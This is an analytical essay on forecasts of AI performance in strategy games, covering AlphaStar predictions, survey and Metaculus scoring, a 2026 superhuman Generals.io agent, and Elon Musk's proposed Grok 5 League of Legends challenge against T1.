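### Irpan's forecasts for AlphaStar

Alex Irpan, a machine-learning researcher who blogs about the field, made three forecasts about AlphaStar in 2019 and later checked them in public. He made the first two in February, soon after DeepMind announced AlphaStar's ten wins over Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. If DeepMind's only change was to remove the program's view of the whole map, he expected that within a year AlphaStar could beat any professional in a best-of-five series, in any matchup and on any maps. If DeepMind also restricted its actions per minute, he thought this was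 less likely, but still more than 50%.

Few other forecasters stated separately what they expected with and without a tighter speed limit. Irpan's target was also unusually precise and, taken literally, very demanding. A program that wins 75% of its games against each of the ten best players would win a best-of-five against any one of them about 90% of the time, but would win all ten matches only about a third of the time. For an even chance of winning all ten, it would have to win about 79% of single games, which corresponds to a lead of about 460 points over each player in Blizzard's rating model.

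When Blizzard announced AlphaStar's ladder games in July, Irpan expected the program to beat everyone. It lost 29 of its 90 final games, and in *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions*, Irpan (2019) called the forecast "rather decidedly wrong".

By then DeepMind had tightened the action limits, so his February forecast for a program without them no longer applied. For the limited program, he lowered his estimate from about 55% to about 45%. He assumed DeepMind was still working on AlphaStar but admitted he had lost track.

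He probably should have lowered it further. About nine of the twelve months had passed. If an event has a 55% chance of happening within a year and is equally likely to come at any time, the chance that it happens in the last three months, given that it hasn't happened before, is

1 − 0.45^(1/4) ≈ 18%

An estimate of 45% makes sense only if most of the progress was likely to come at the end of the year. There was some reason to expect this, since AlphaStar was still climbing the ladder when DeepMind stopped training it. But in about three months, AlphaStar would have had to go from losing a third of its ladder games to beating every professional.

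No match of this kind had been published by the end of February 2020. But the 45% forecast can't be scored as a failure, because it assumed continued work and DeepMind had already said it might pause, so only the July forecast has a clear result.

Irpan also explained why he and others had expected more from AlphaStar's play. In chess and Go, a program can become superhuman only by finding better moves than people do, so the best programs taught players new strategies. A StarCraft player must also carry out the moves. The rough consensus Irpan had seen was that AlphaStar still had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game and won through very good mechanics.

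He didn't think this was a fault in the program. He argued that if a game rewards ordinary decisions carried out very well, it is no surprise that training produces them. This is a reasonable defence of AlphaStar, but it also means that a forecast of when a program will win is not a forecast of when it will understand StarCraft better than people do.

### How much an announcement reveals

Irpan blamed his July mistake on "overcorrecting for announcement bias". DeepMind had usually announced results only when it was very confident in them. It had kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui private for three months and AlphaStar's December wins private for about one. So when Irpan heard about the ladder games, he assumed AlphaStar could already beat everyone.

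He later suspected that DeepMind had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons. Players had to opt in, so DeepMind could hardly have run it without telling them. If so, the announcement showed only that DeepMind thought AlphaStar was worth testing against people.

An example with invented percentages shows how much this matters. Suppose Irpan had thought there was a 50% chance that AlphaStar could beat everyone. If DeepMind would announce a ladder test 90% of the time when its program was that good, and only 10% of the time when it wasn't, the announcement should raise his estimate to 90%. But if DeepMind would also want to test a weaker program 60% of the time, and had to announce any test, the same news should raise it only to 60%. Irpan made this kind of error when he treated the announcement of an experiment as the announcement of a result.

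Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake by assuming that a laboratory has made no progress because it has announced none. In the autumn of 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers when a program would outperform professional testers on all Atari games. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2024. Among the 15 who estimated the chance of success within one year, the median estimate was 10%. About six months later, DeepMind published Agent57, which beat the human benchmark on Atari games.

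These experts in the field were asked shortly before the event and still put it four years too late. Outsiders can't see how far a laboratory has got, so a forecaster needs to leave some probability for a sudden success even when there is no news. This was a good reason for Irpan to keep some probability on a dramatic improvement by February 2020, but not to expect one in July.

### The question about a top-ten player

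Metaculus users had forecast a slightly later date for an "impressive" win over a professional than the actual one. Another Metaculus question, *When will an AI defeat one of the top-10 StarCraft 2 players?*, set a harder target and drew 154 forecasters. It resolved as "above upper bound", meaning that the event had not happened by 30 November 2023, the latest date the question allowed. The forecasters' final combined estimate gave this outcome about an 85% chance.

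The two questions sound similar, but the first resolved in January 2019 and the event in the second had still not happened almost five years later. DeepMind had described Komincz as one of the ten strongest Protoss players, but many players in that group are not among the ten strongest across all three races. A forecaster who overlooked this difference could have thought that AlphaStar had already met the harder target.

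The games at BlizzCon in November 2019 came closest to meeting the criterion. AlphaStar reportedly won 4–1 against Joona Sotala, who would have been on almost any list of the top ten players, but these games evidently did not count.

It is unclear whether Metaculus considered and rejected the BlizzCon games. If the question opened after BlizzCon, the games came too early to count. If it was already open, there were good reasons to leave them out, since Sotala reportedly played without his own equipment and the score is second-hand. A judge who accepted such games would have had to decide how much of a handicap a top player can have and still count as one.

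The title also doesn't specify whether winning one game counts as defeating someone. This matters a lot for a program somewhat weaker than its opponent. If it wins 20% of its games, it has an 89% chance of winning at least one game out of ten, but only a 6% chance of winning a best-of-five match. If one game was enough, DeepMind could probably have met the target with its 2019 program just by arranging more games, but winning a match would have required a considerably stronger program.

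The title doesn't mention control speed either. AlphaStar would have had a better chance against a top-ten player with the raw interface and higher action caps of December 2018 than with the settings it used on the ladder. So a forecaster had to guess how strong the program would be, whether anyone would arrange a match, and which limits the players would agree to.

### What the later surveys asked

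Researchers continued to forecast progress in games, but Zhang and colleagues dropped StarCraft from the next large survey, in 2019. They kept 18 of the tasks from 2016 and added four, including one labeled "Beat human game speedruns", which is easy to misread as a question about playing faster than people.

The full question is when AI will surpass human performance at speedruns of open-world video games, such as Minecraft or those in the Grand Theft Auto series. In a speedrun, a player tries to finish a game as fast as possible. The combined forecast reached 50% in early or mid-2025, depending on how the answers are pooled.

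This date is weak evidence about when programs will beat top StarCraft players. A speedrunner races against the clock and can practise the same route thousands of times, without an opponent who hides buildings or changes plan after studying earlier games. Fast, accurate control helps greatly in a speedrun, and the question doesn't limit it, so a program could meet this target and still lose easily to a prepared StarCraft professional.

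The next two surveys included the StarCraft task with its 2016 wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the answers of 738 researchers in the summer of 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. In 2023 each task received about 250 answers, compared with 24 for StarCraft in 2016, so one or two unusual respondents could no longer change the result much.

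Keeping the old wording made the surveys easier to compare, but respondents still had to decide for themselves whether an inhumanly fast program would count. Players had argued for years about AlphaStar's bursts of commands.

An early version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six tasks out of 39 that the combined 2023 forecast put more than ten years away. They include proving publishable theorems and wiring a house, but not StarCraft. The researchers therefore expected at least an even chance of success at StarCraft by October 2033.

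This was later than in the 2016 survey, whose combined forecast reached 50% in mid-2022. But the change doesn't show that researchers had become more pessimistic about the game, because they answered in years from the time of the survey. Even someone who thought a laboratory could already build the program could not give a date before October 2023. The same limit affects other tasks with early forecasts. Grace and colleagues found that 15 of 18 dates had moved later since 2016, and some of them were almost bound to. AI Impacts had kept every old task in the survey, whether or not it judged that a program had already done the task.

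### Scoring the 2016 survey

Zhang and colleagues scored the 2016 survey by counting only tasks that a program had publicly completed, so that they did not have to judge what a laboratory could have built. Their pooling method moves the even-odds date for StarCraft from mid-2022 to spring 2023. They then used the pooled curve for each task to simulate 10,000 possible outcomes. The simulations had an average of 3.9 tasks complete by 1 January 2022, and 95% of them had between one and seven.

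The actual number was two (poker and Atari). This is consistent with the forecasts, but the test is weak because any number from one to seven would have passed. It also can't show whether the researchers were right about StarCraft in particular.

Zhang and colleagues did not count StarCraft as complete because AlphaStar had not beaten the very best players. Their verdict fits the survey's wording, but their description of AlphaStar contains two mistakes. They write that it used video input, but it received lists of units, so it would have failed the survey's interface condition even if it had beaten the champion. They also equate the top 0.15% of European players with roughly 1,000 people, although 0.15% of about 90,000 active players is 135.

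In February 2023 another researcher scored all 32 tasks from the 2016 survey separately, using the median answers of people who had given years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. A task counted as "feasible" if a laboratory could complete it with up to a year of work, so the researcher treated a task as feasible by early 2022, five and a half years after the survey, if a program had publicly completed it by February 2023. The forecast for each task was the highest of the three probabilities whose date had passed, or 10% if none had.

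The measure was the Brier score, the average over all tasks of

(f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the task was feasible and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The survey scored 0.21, with ten of the 32 tasks counted as feasible.

The researcher first counted StarCraft as feasible, and the score was 0.19. On 3 March, the researcher changed the verdicts on StarCraft and on a task about explaining a program's moves in a computer game, and the score rose to 0.21. The whole increase came from the second task, which had a forecast of 10%. Counting it as feasible raised its contribution from 0.01 to 0.81. The StarCraft change did not affect the score. StarCraft's median dates were 2, 5 and 10 years, so its forecast after five and a half years was 50%, and a 50% forecast adds 0.25 to the total whether or not the event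 happens.

Rounding the forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90% loses some information. The gamma curve that fits the three StarCraft dates gives about 56% after five and a half years. With this figure, StarCraft would contribute 0.32 if the task was not feasible and 0.19 if it was. The researchers put the odds close to even, so neither verdict can make their forecast look very good or very bad.

The overall score is also almost identical to the 0.215 that someone would have scored by giving every task a 31% chance, the share of tasks that succeeded (10 of 32). But the survey's respondents did not know that share in advance, and rounding their forecasts down probably made their score worse. Shuffling their forecasts among the tasks would have produced a worse score, about 0.27 on average. The score is therefore modest evidence that the respondents could tell which tasks would come sooner.

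Moving all their dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 worsened the score, to 0.26 and 0.29 respectively, which suggests that the forecasts as a whole were not badly biased. But the exact size of the difference doesn't mean much, because many of the median answers were exactly 5 years, so a small shift can take a forecast from 50% to 10%.

The researcher concluded that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. Seven of the 32 tasks required a program to play a game well. The rounded forecasts for these add up to 2.7 expected successes, but the researcher counted only poker as a success. Zhang and colleagues would also count Atari. Because there were only seven game tasks and judges disagreed about one, the evidence that progress in games was slow is weak.

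It is even weaker evidence that games were harder than experts thought. OpenAI retired its Dota 2 program in 2019, and DeepMind stopped publishing attempts to beat StarCraft champions. If laboratories had put as much effort into games as into language models, more of these tasks might have counted as feasible. The scoring method counts a task as infeasible if nobody finished it, even if someone could have. The researcher acknowledged that this probably made the count of feasible tasks too low.

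### Separating difficulty from lack of effort

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking when a program would have done a task and its makers would have made the result public, instead of when the task would be feasible. This makes forecasts much easier to score, but respondents have to predict what laboratories will choose to do as well as what they can do.

Researchers had expected the puzzle game Angry Birds to be among the first tasks completed. Among those who answered in 2019 with probabilities for fixed years, the median probability of success within five years was 90%. By 2022 no program had met the target, and Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. Perhaps no large laboratory had tried, since university groups with limited computing power had won the annual competition in most years. The competition's organisers thought instead that current methods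 were badly suited to the game. One serious attempt by a large laboratory would have helped to decide between these explanations, as it would for StarCraft.

A forecaster can deal with this by estimating each step separately:

P(recorded win) = P(feasible) × P(a laboratory tries and wins, if feasible) × P(the judge counts it)

The 2016 survey gives roughly a 54% chance that the StarCraft task would be feasible by the end of November 2023. At about that time, Metaculus users put the chance that a program had beaten a top-ten player at about 15%. Both forecasts could be reasonable, even though they seem to conflict. If the survey was right about feasibility, the product of the last two factors would have to be about 0.15/0.54, or 28%.

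The comparison is rough because the two questions set different targets and the Metaculus users could see that no match was coming. But it does show how much a forecast depends on the effort laboratories are expected to make. If the forecasters had learned that a laboratory was committed to playing top professionals every year under agreed rules, they could reasonably have raised their estimate from 15% towards 50% without changing their minds about how hard StarCraft is.

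The formula also helps identify what went wrong with a forecast. In July 2019 Irpan misjudged how good the program was because he had read too much into an announcement. His forecast for February 2020 had no clear result because DeepMind seems to have stopped trying. If Metaculus rejected the BlizzCon games, the outcome depended on what the judge would accept. Better knowledge of machine learning would have helped mainly with the July 2019 error.

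It is still too early to call the 2016 survey's StarCraft forecast a failure. The pooled curves give roughly a 60–75% chance, depending on the method, that the task would be feasible by October 2026. Even if no laboratory could build such a program today, the researchers would have been only moderately overconfident. They may have been right if a laboratory could build one but has not done so.

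## Generals.io and League of Legends: two tests with limited control speed

Nobody has shown that a StarCraft program can consistently beat the best players at human speed. In 2026 a small team in Prague came close to showing this for Generals.io, a much simpler browser game whose rules allow every player the same number of moves. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that led the game's public ranking. A few months earlier, Elon Musk had proposed a much harder test. He wanted Grok 5, a planned model from his AI company xAI, to play the world's best League of Legends team while seeing, reacting and clicking no better than a person.

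### A game with two moves a second

Generals.io takes place on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each player starts with one base, called a general, and wins by capturing the opponent's. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them. The general produces one unit every second turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns adds one unit every 50 turns.

The map also has 9 to 11 neutral castles, which add a very simple form of economy management. Capturing a castle uses up 40 to 50 units, but the castle then produces a unit every second turn, the same rate as 25 ordinary cells combined. A castle captured with 45 units takes 90 turns to replace them, and its owner has a smaller army in the meantime.

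Each turn in Generals.io lasts half a second, and both players' moves take effect at the same time. On each turn, a player can pass or move units from one cell to a neighbouring cell, sending either half of them or all but one. A player can therefore make at most 120 moves a minute, or ten in five seconds, whereas AlphaStar could issue 50 commands in five seconds in December 2018.

Ordinary players use most of this allowance. To check their simulator, Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games, which contained 6.3 million moves over 3.9 million turns. Each game had two players, so the average player moved on about 81% of turns, or 97 times a minute. A program that moved every turn would make only 23% more moves, and some of the turns that people skip are probably deliberate passes.

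The rules of Generals.io also leave almost no room for unit control in a fight. When two armies meet, their units cancel one for one, so an army of 30 always beats an army of 20 and has 10 units left. In StarCraft, a player can beat a larger force by pulling back damaged units.

The program still has some advantages in speed. It took a median of 32 milliseconds to choose a move, and never more than 45 after the first turn of a game. A person who needs 250 milliseconds to notice an enemy army has only another 250 to choose and enter a reply before the turn ends, so the reply will often come a turn late. In a chase at one cell a turn, that delay shifts the gap by one cell in the program's favor. The program also reads the exact number of units on every visible cell at once. Running the same program with a delay of one turn would have shown how much its quick responses helped, but the paper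 reports no such test.

### What the agent receives and how it trained

The agent gets the game state through the game's public API, not from screen images. Each turn, it receives 38 grids of numbers. For example, one gives the number of units on each visible cell, and others record the last enemy army seen on a cell that is now hidden and how long ago it was seen.

It also receives the opponent's total army and total land for the last 512 turns. Human players can see the current totals on a scoreboard and can draw inferences from them. For example, if the opponent's army suddenly shrinks by 45 units without a battle while their land grows by one cell, the opponent has probably captured a castle.

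A transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, processes all this with about 15 million parameters. It divides the board into blocks of three by three cells, estimates the chance of winning, and gives a probability to each of nine options for every cell: pass, or send all or half of the units in one of four directions. The largest board has 4,761 such options, many illegal at any given moment, compared with an estimated 100 million or more for StarCraft II.

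Straka and colleagues found some evidence that the network infers the hidden general's location. They examined its 56 attention heads, which weight different parts of the board, and found one that tended to give more weight to the block containing the opponent's general. After the two sides had met but before the general was visible, this head gave the most weight to the correct block on 32% of turns, and to that block or one next to it on 79%. Random guesses would have scored 1.6% and 12%. This doesn't prove that the agent's moves depend on that head.

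The agent learned without human games. It received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no other reward. An untrained agent moves at random and almost never captures a distant general, so it would have had almost no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore started the two generals two to six cells apart. Whenever the agent won at least 60% of 512 test games against a random player, they moved the generals further apart, until it was training at the distances of the real game.

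Training then repeated the same cycle thousands of times. The agent played about a million turns against its current version. For each move, the system estimated an advantage A, which is how much better or worse the game went than expected. It then adjusted the network to increase the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where ρ is the new probability of the move divided by the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. If a move turned out well, the system gains nothing by making it more than 20% likelier in one cycle. This stops a few lucky games from changing the agent's play too abruptly.

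In many positions the game is already decided, so the moves have advantages close to zero and the system can learn little from them. It therefore kept only the quarter of moves with the largest advantages, positive or negative. In a smaller experiment, this cut the time for one cycle from about 20 seconds to nine. After 24 hours, agents trained on a selection of moves had an average rating 150 to 250 Elo points higher than agents trained on every move.

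The second addition was to play with an average of the network's past parameters instead of the latest ones. After each cycle, the average changed slightly:

new average = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current parameters

From the 4,000th cycle on, the averaged version led the latest version by a mean of 65 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 59% of games against it. By the 39,000th cycle, the lead had fallen to 32 points. Straka and colleagues suggest that the averaged version, which covers roughly the last thousand cycles, retains skills against opponents that the latest version no longer plays.

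DeepMind used a league of past and specialised opponents for a similar purpose, while this agent trained only against its current self. Its success shows that a real-time strategy program doesn't always need a league to avoid cycling through the same strategies. But Generals.io has no races and no unit types that counter one another, so its strategies may be less prone to cycles than StarCraft's.

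The final run took seven days on four Nvidia H200 chips, or 672 chip-hours. At two dollars an hour, the price assumed earlier for AlphaStar's chips, it cost about $1,300, compared with $800,000 for AlphaStar. AlphaStar used about 600 times as many chip-hours, though its chips were older and slower. The experiments that compared training methods took up to 2,900 more hours. Much of the saving came from the game's simplicity, which lets the researchers' simulator run over 40 million turns a second on one chip. By the end of training, the agent had played about 40 billion turns, or 630 years at normal speed. It then ran on a laptop without a graphics chip.

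### First place on the ladder

From 8 April to 8 June 2026, a single fixed version of the agent played on the public ladder under two accounts. It won 946 of its 1,147 rated games (82.5%), and one of the accounts ranked first in all ten weekly standings that overlapped this period.

The standings alone are weaker evidence than they look. They cover the same accounts from week to week, so they aren't ten separate tests. The site also ranks players by its estimate of their skill minus three times the uncertainty of that estimate. Uncertainty falls as a player completes more games, which helped the agent because no other player in the top ten had more than 403 games in the period.

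Straka and colleagues therefore recalculated everyone's rating from all 173,776 ranked games, merging accounts whose owners had confirmed them. Each player started at 1500, and after every game the rating changed by

K × (result − expected result)

where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. A larger K makes recent games count for more. A rating mainly reflects about the last 40 games when K is 10, and only the last ten when K is 40. To see how easily luck could have put the agent first, the researchers drew 62 days at random from the 62 days of play, allowing repeats, and recalculated the ratings. They did this 20,000 times.

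| K | Agent's lead over the next player | Another player at least as high | Same, among players with 100 or more games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 154 points | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 137 points | 6% | 3% |
| 40 | 156 points | 25% | 11% |

The 25% mostly reflects how unreliable ratings based on ten games are, since among more than 14,000 players somebody is usually on a good run. A K of 10 makes better use of the agent's long record, and the international chess federation uses the same value for its strongest players. With a K of 20, the agent's lead is significant at the usual 5% level only if players with fewer than 100 games are excluded, and the researchers acknowledge that they chose such thresholds afterwards.

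They also used OpenSkill, the rating system behind the site's own standings. Among players with at least 100 games, it gave the agent a 98–99% chance of being the strongest. When they assumed that a player's rating becomes less certain while the player is inactive, the agent still ranked first, but that chance fell to 65–72%.

The agent's own games are easier to interpret. The first four rows below show its record against human players, grouped by the players' rating at the time. The last two rows show its games against the two highest-rated humans, including 15 games played between the end of the two months and 20 September.

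| Opponent | Wins–losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rated below 80 | 306–40 | 88% |
| Rated 80–89 | 198–37 | 84% |
| Rated 90–99 | 263–67 | 80% |
| Rated 100 or more | 110–48 | 70% |
| Mithraaaa | 189–67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32–18 | 64% |

The Generals.io community regards Mithraaaa as the best player of all time. If the agent and Mithraaaa were equally strong, the agent would do as well as it did over their 256 games less than once in 10^14 attempts. Under the same assumption, the chance of its result in 50 games against shimatetsu is 3.2%, which is much weaker evidence that the agent is stronger.

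The timing of the games weakens the evidence further. In the original two months, the agent's record against shimatetsu was 25–17, and an equal player would do at least that well 14% of the time. The agent then won seven of eight later games, which brought the figure below 5%, to 3.2%. The test assumes that the number of games didn't depend on the results. If the researchers stopped counting when the record looked convincing, the true figure would be higher.

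The agent is very probably stronger than both players, but it can still lose to them. At these win rates, it would win about 88% of best-of-five matches against Mithraaaa and about 75% against shimatetsu.

### Whether opponents could learn to beat it

The Generals.io agent was much easier for opponents to recognize and study than AlphaStar, which played anonymously. It used the same two accounts throughout, one of them with the obviously technical name "L_7d_gae90_30k_ema", and anyone could watch its replays. The network never changed, so a trick that worked once had a good chance of working again.

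Mithraaaa had 256 games to find such a trick. The agent won 74% of their games during the two months and five of the seven after that. Seven games are too few to detect a small improvement, but a reliable way of beating the agent would probably have shown up. This is good evidence that the agent lacks the kind of weakness that visitors found in OpenAI's one-on-one Dota program within a day.

However, the players had no particular reason to search for the agent's weaknesses, since they met it through ordinary matchmaking, with no arranged matches and no prize for beating it. KataGo also seemed unbeatable until researchers trained a program to attack it, and nobody appears to have tried this with the Generals.io agent. Its training code is public and a full training run is cheap, so such a test would be fairly easy. If an attacker found a simple trick that a person could copy, the agent's record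 would be weaker evidence of how it would do against people who had prepared for it.

Even so, the agent came closer than AlphaStar did to winning consistently at limited speed. It won clearly more than half of the hundreds of games it played against the best humans, who were free to adapt.

How far this carries over to StarCraft is much less certain. Generals.io has one kind of unit, no choice of race, and no buildings to construct. A player gives one order per turn, while a StarCraft player may run several bases and fight in three places at once. The scoreboard shows the size of the opponent's army, which a StarCraft player has to scout to learn. The average game in the replayed sample lasted 388 turns, or a little over three minutes.

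Human competition is also weaker in Generals.io than in StarCraft. StarCraft has had full-time professionals competing for prize money for more than 20 years, while Generals.io has an active community of several thousand players. Its best players may therefore be further from the best possible play and easier to overtake.

Acting fast gives little advantage in Generals.io, yet a program that learned only from wins and losses overtook the best players. The result is therefore still useful to a forecaster who thought that programs beat people at these games mainly through speed. Progress was also quick. In 2025, zero v3, an earlier program by two of the same researchers, had only reached the top 25. The new agent won 22 of 23 games against zero v3 and lost the other because of a failed connection.

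### Musk's challenge to the best League of Legends team

League of Legends, by Riot Games, is a battle game between two teams of five, played much like Dota 2. It isn't a full RTS game, because each player controls a single character, called a champion, and nobody gathers resources with workers or builds an army.

On 25 November 2025, Musk wrote on X that he wanted Grok 5 to play "the best human team" in 2026. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* says the post expressed confidence that Grok 5 could win, but neither that article nor other reports mention a probability.

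Musk promised unusually strict conditions. Grok would watch the game only through a camera pointed at a monitor, with no better than normal human vision, and would have human limits on its reaction time and click rate. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), those limits would match average human abilities, but according to IBTimes Australia, Grok would be no faster than a professional player. A program with average reactions would start at a disadvantage against professionals.

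The Korean team T1, which had just won its third world championship in a row, replied on X that it was ready. Riot co-founder Marc Merrill answered Musk with "Let's Discuss :)" (Sheep Esports, 2025). Former professional Yiliang "Doublelift" Peng promised to shave his head if he lost to Grok.

T1's best-known player is Lee Sang-hyeok, or Faker, whom many consider the greatest in the game's history. At a press conference in Seoul that December, he said that AI might already have beaten humans at chess, but "I believe we can win the match next year". According to IBTimes Australia, he thought hidden information, teamwork, adapting during the game, and psychology would be difficult for a program.

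Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Hidden information didn't stop OpenAI Five from beating OG at Dota 2, and teamwork was probably one of its strengths. Grok might have the same advantage, but nobody has said whether one model would control all five champions or how many cameras it would use.

Adaptation is a better reason for confidence. OpenAI Five had a restricted choice of heroes and an enormous amount of practice, whereas Musk's conditions require Grok to learn League of Legends by reading about it and experimenting. If that rules out millions of practice games, Grok would have far less experience of unusual situations than earlier programs. But if "experimenting" includes unlimited self-play, the condition hardly restricts xAI.

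LoLNow's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the "best human team"* (2025) compares the proposed match with OG's 2–0 defeat by OpenAI Five. The comparison is too favourable to Grok, because OpenAI Five did not have to take its input from a screen.

### What the camera adds

The Generals.io agent, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five all received the state of the game as data. A program that plays League of Legends through a camera must find each champion in a crowded picture, estimate the champion's health from the length of a coloured bar, and detect which of the champion's abilities are ready. A mistake can make the program start a fight it will lose. The program also sees only a small overview map and the part of the map on the screen, and has to move the view to see more.

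The limit on vision is less strict than it sounds. From 60 centimetres away, a person with 20/20 vision can distinguish details about 0.17 millimetres apart. The pixels on an ordinary 24-inch monitor are about 0.28 millimetres apart, so normal eyesight can distinguish them. But human vision is this sharp only in the central two degrees or so, and the monitor spans nearly 50, so a player has to look away from a fight to read the overview map. A camera records the whole screen equally sharply, so Grok could watch both at once unless the rules also limited where it could look.

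Reaction time is probably a bigger obstacle for a large model. Suppose the camera takes 60 pictures a second and each needs 30 milliseconds to reach the program. The next picture comes about 8 milliseconds after an event on average, so a program matching a person's 250-millisecond reaction time has roughly 210 milliseconds to recognise the event, choose a response and click. The Generals.io agent chose its moves in 32 milliseconds, but it has a small network and receives exact numbers rather than pictures.

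Assuming a language model generates 100 tokens a second, it would take 100 milliseconds to write a ten-token command, which is fast enough to match human reactions. Writing 30 tokens of reasoning first would raise the total to 400 milliseconds, which is too slow. To match human reactions, the model would have to act without first reasoning in words, and it would lose some of the ability that makes it useful for planning.

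Evidence on how fast current models can play from video is scarce, and xAI doesn't appear to have published any for Grok. In the StarCraft experiment by Xu and colleagues, an older language model made a decision about every 1.7 seconds, almost seven times a human's reaction time, even though it didn't have to interpret images. The result is a poor guide to what a model from late 2026 could do.

xAI could avoid much of the delay by dividing the work. A large model could decide every few seconds what the team should do, while a small, fast network watched the screen and controlled the champions. Or Grok could write a program before the match, as coding agents have done for StarCraft II, although their programs used the raw interface and this one would have to read a picture. Either approach would make a win more likely. But people would then disagree about whether Grok 5 had won, or a specialised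 program that carried its name.

The limits also don't restrict accuracy. Players have to aim many League of Legends abilities at a moving opponent, so a program that clicks no faster than a person could still hit more often. Players would probably dispute a win that came from better aim, as they did after AlphaStar's matches in December 2018.

### What happened in 2026

By April 2026 the match still had no date. IBTimes Australia reported rumours linking unknown accounts with very high win rates on the Korean server to AI training, but xAI had not confirmed them. As of late 2026, no date, trial game, match or formal postponement appears to have been announced.

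Grok 5 is late. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that xAI was still preparing Grok 4.8 for release on 10 November. Musk said Grok 5 should overtake Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 within two or three months, which means January or February 2027. His estimate may be wrong in either direction, but a match with Grok 5 before the end of 2026 looks very unlikely.

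Traders on the prediction market Polymarket, who buy and sell shares that pay out if an event happens, had doubted the forecast from early on. PolyPulse's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?* (2026), a page that tracks the market, showed a price of 11.5% in mid-March. The price on Polymarket's *Will Grok AI beat T1 in 2026?* had fallen to 3% by late August.

The shorter time left could explain most of that fall. If Grok had an 11.5% chance in March of winning within the remaining 294 days, and the win was equally likely to come on any of them, its chance in late August, with 130 days left, would be about 5%. The market was also small enough that a few people could have moved the price. Struct, another tracking site, counted 166 traders and about $27,000 in trades by June.

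The price is weak evidence of how well Grok would play, because the market resolves to "No" if there is no match by 31 December. A 3% chance of a recorded win could reflect a 6% chance of a match and a 50% chance of winning it, or a 30% chance of a match and a 10% chance of winning it. A forecaster who was sure that Grok could beat T1 might still have refused to buy at 3% because nobody had set a date.

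The market's conditions also differ from Musk's. They allow any version of Grok, omit the camera and the speed limits, and specify T1 rather than the best team. T1 lost 3–1 to the European team G2 and was eliminated from the 2026 Mid-Season Invitational, an international tournament (Sheep Esports, 2026). A win over T1 might therefore settle the market without showing that Grok could beat the best team.
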